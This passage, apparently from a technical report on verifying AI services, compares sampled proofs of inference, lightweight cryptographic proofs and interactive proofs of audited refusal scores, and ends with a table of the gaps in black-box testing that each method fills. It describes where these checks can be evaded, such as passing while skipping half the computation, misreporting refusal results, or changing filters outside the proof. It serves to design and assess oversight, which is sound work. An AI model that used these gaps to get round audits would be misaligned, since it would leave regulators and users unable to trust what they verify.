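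Song's design leaves the service's ordinary rounded arithmetic unchanged and proves only a random sample of the calculation. If a share $\sigma$ of the calculation is wrong, $k$ samples all miss it with probability $(1-\sigma)^k$. This has to be extremely small, because a provider could make many attempts in private and publish only one that passes. Song allows for $2^{64}$ attempts. With $\sigma = 1/2$ and 105 samples, the chance that any of them succeeds is at most

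$$2^{64} \times 2^{-105} = 2^{-41}$$

or less than one in two trillion.

At this default setting, however, a provider could skip just under half of the calculation or replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song argues that the common ways of saving money, such as using a smaller model or compressing all the weights, affect far more than half. Lowering the threshold to 10% requires 691 samples instead of 105 from each of three parts of the process, and makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

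Another option is to prove much less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a protocol that records a commitment to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then opens only the values along a path through the network. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds, but the proof must include some of the model's weights.

If every answer came with an exact proof, a user who typed a secret trigger would receive either the approved model's answer or one without a valid proof. What a proof covers depends on the statement that the provider proves. Song's design covers hidden system prompts and the sampling rule, but its first version excludes content from other models, such as separate safety classifiers. Providers could commit to those models and prove their outputs too, though this would take more computation. None of these proofs shows which computer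 produced the answer. Song's proof shows that the provider has a suitable calculation for the answer, which is enough for matching.

### Interactive proofs of an audited score

All the evidence so far concerns the system that produced an answer. A regulator may also need to know whether the audited score still holds, for instance after an authorised change. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how a model's owner can do most of the work of checking this without the auditor having to trust the owner's results.

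Suppose the owner claims that a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests, while the true rate is 97%. In the simplest version of the method, the auditor chooses 10,000 test requests at random, and the owner reports whether the model refused each one. To support the false claim, the owner has to misreport about 100 results, or 1%. If the auditor repeats 299 of the tests, chosen at random, there is a 95% chance of finding at least one misreported result.

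Let $g$ be the gap between the error the auditor will accept and the error the test has to catch. The owner performs on the order of $1/g^2$ evaluations and the auditor on the order of $1/g$. Couteau and colleagues prove that neither number can be substantially reduced. Without the owner's help, the auditor would have to perform on the order of $1/g^2$ evaluations. The reduction in the auditor's work matters most when a person has to judge each answer.

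If the test requests must come from real users, the auditor still has to collect about $1/g^2$ of them, even though it evaluates only a few. A public program that generates test requests removes the need to collect them. The parties first fix the model, the program and the scoring rules, then use a public random value, such as a later lottery draw, to select the requests. The owner evaluates them once, and any number of auditors can check the result with little work.

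The two sides also have to judge answers nearly the same way. For yes-or-no judgments, the guarantee holds only if they disagree on less than $g/2$ of cases. If the gap $g$ is one percentage point, they must disagree on less than 0.5% of cases, which may be hard to achieve for borderline refusals.

The certificate applies only to the kind of requests used in the test. If generated requests differ from real ones by a total variation distance of 0.03, the real refusal rate may differ by up to three additional percentage points. Couteau and colleagues also assume that the model stays fixed, so any later change requires a new certificate. The method therefore needs a hash or attestation to show that the auditor's 299 tests and the public's requests reach the same model. The certificate covers only the layers that were active during the evaluation, so if both sides test the bare model, it doesn't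 cover the public service's filters.

### Which gaps each kind of evidence fills

The table assumes that the conditions described above hold, such as a correctly configured chip or a verifier with the right weights.

| Gap left by a black-box test | Hash of the weights | Attestation | Recomputing sampled answers | Proof of inference | Interactive proof of a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare inputs | Filled for the weights | Filled if every answer has a signature | Only if the sample includes them | Filled if every answer has an exact proof | Not filled |
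| Other users, regions or times | Only the servers inspected, on that day | Filled for users who check signatures | As far as the sample extends | Filled for users who check proofs | Not filled |
| Recognised probes | Filled for the weights | Filled | Filled if the auditor selects answers afterwards | Filled | Not filled |
| A changed system prompt | Only with a separate hash | Filled if the report includes it | Filled if the verifier has the approved prompt | Filled if the proof includes it | Only its effect on the score |
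| Changed sampling settings | Not filled | Filled if the report includes them | Filled with a shared seed | Filled by some systems | Only their effect on the score |
| Changed filters, routing or tools | Mostly not filled | Only the parts inside the protected hardware | Mostly not filled | Mostly not filled | Only if active in the evaluation |
| Effect of an authorised change on the audited score | Not filled | Not filled | Not filled | Not filled | Filled for the kind of requests tested |
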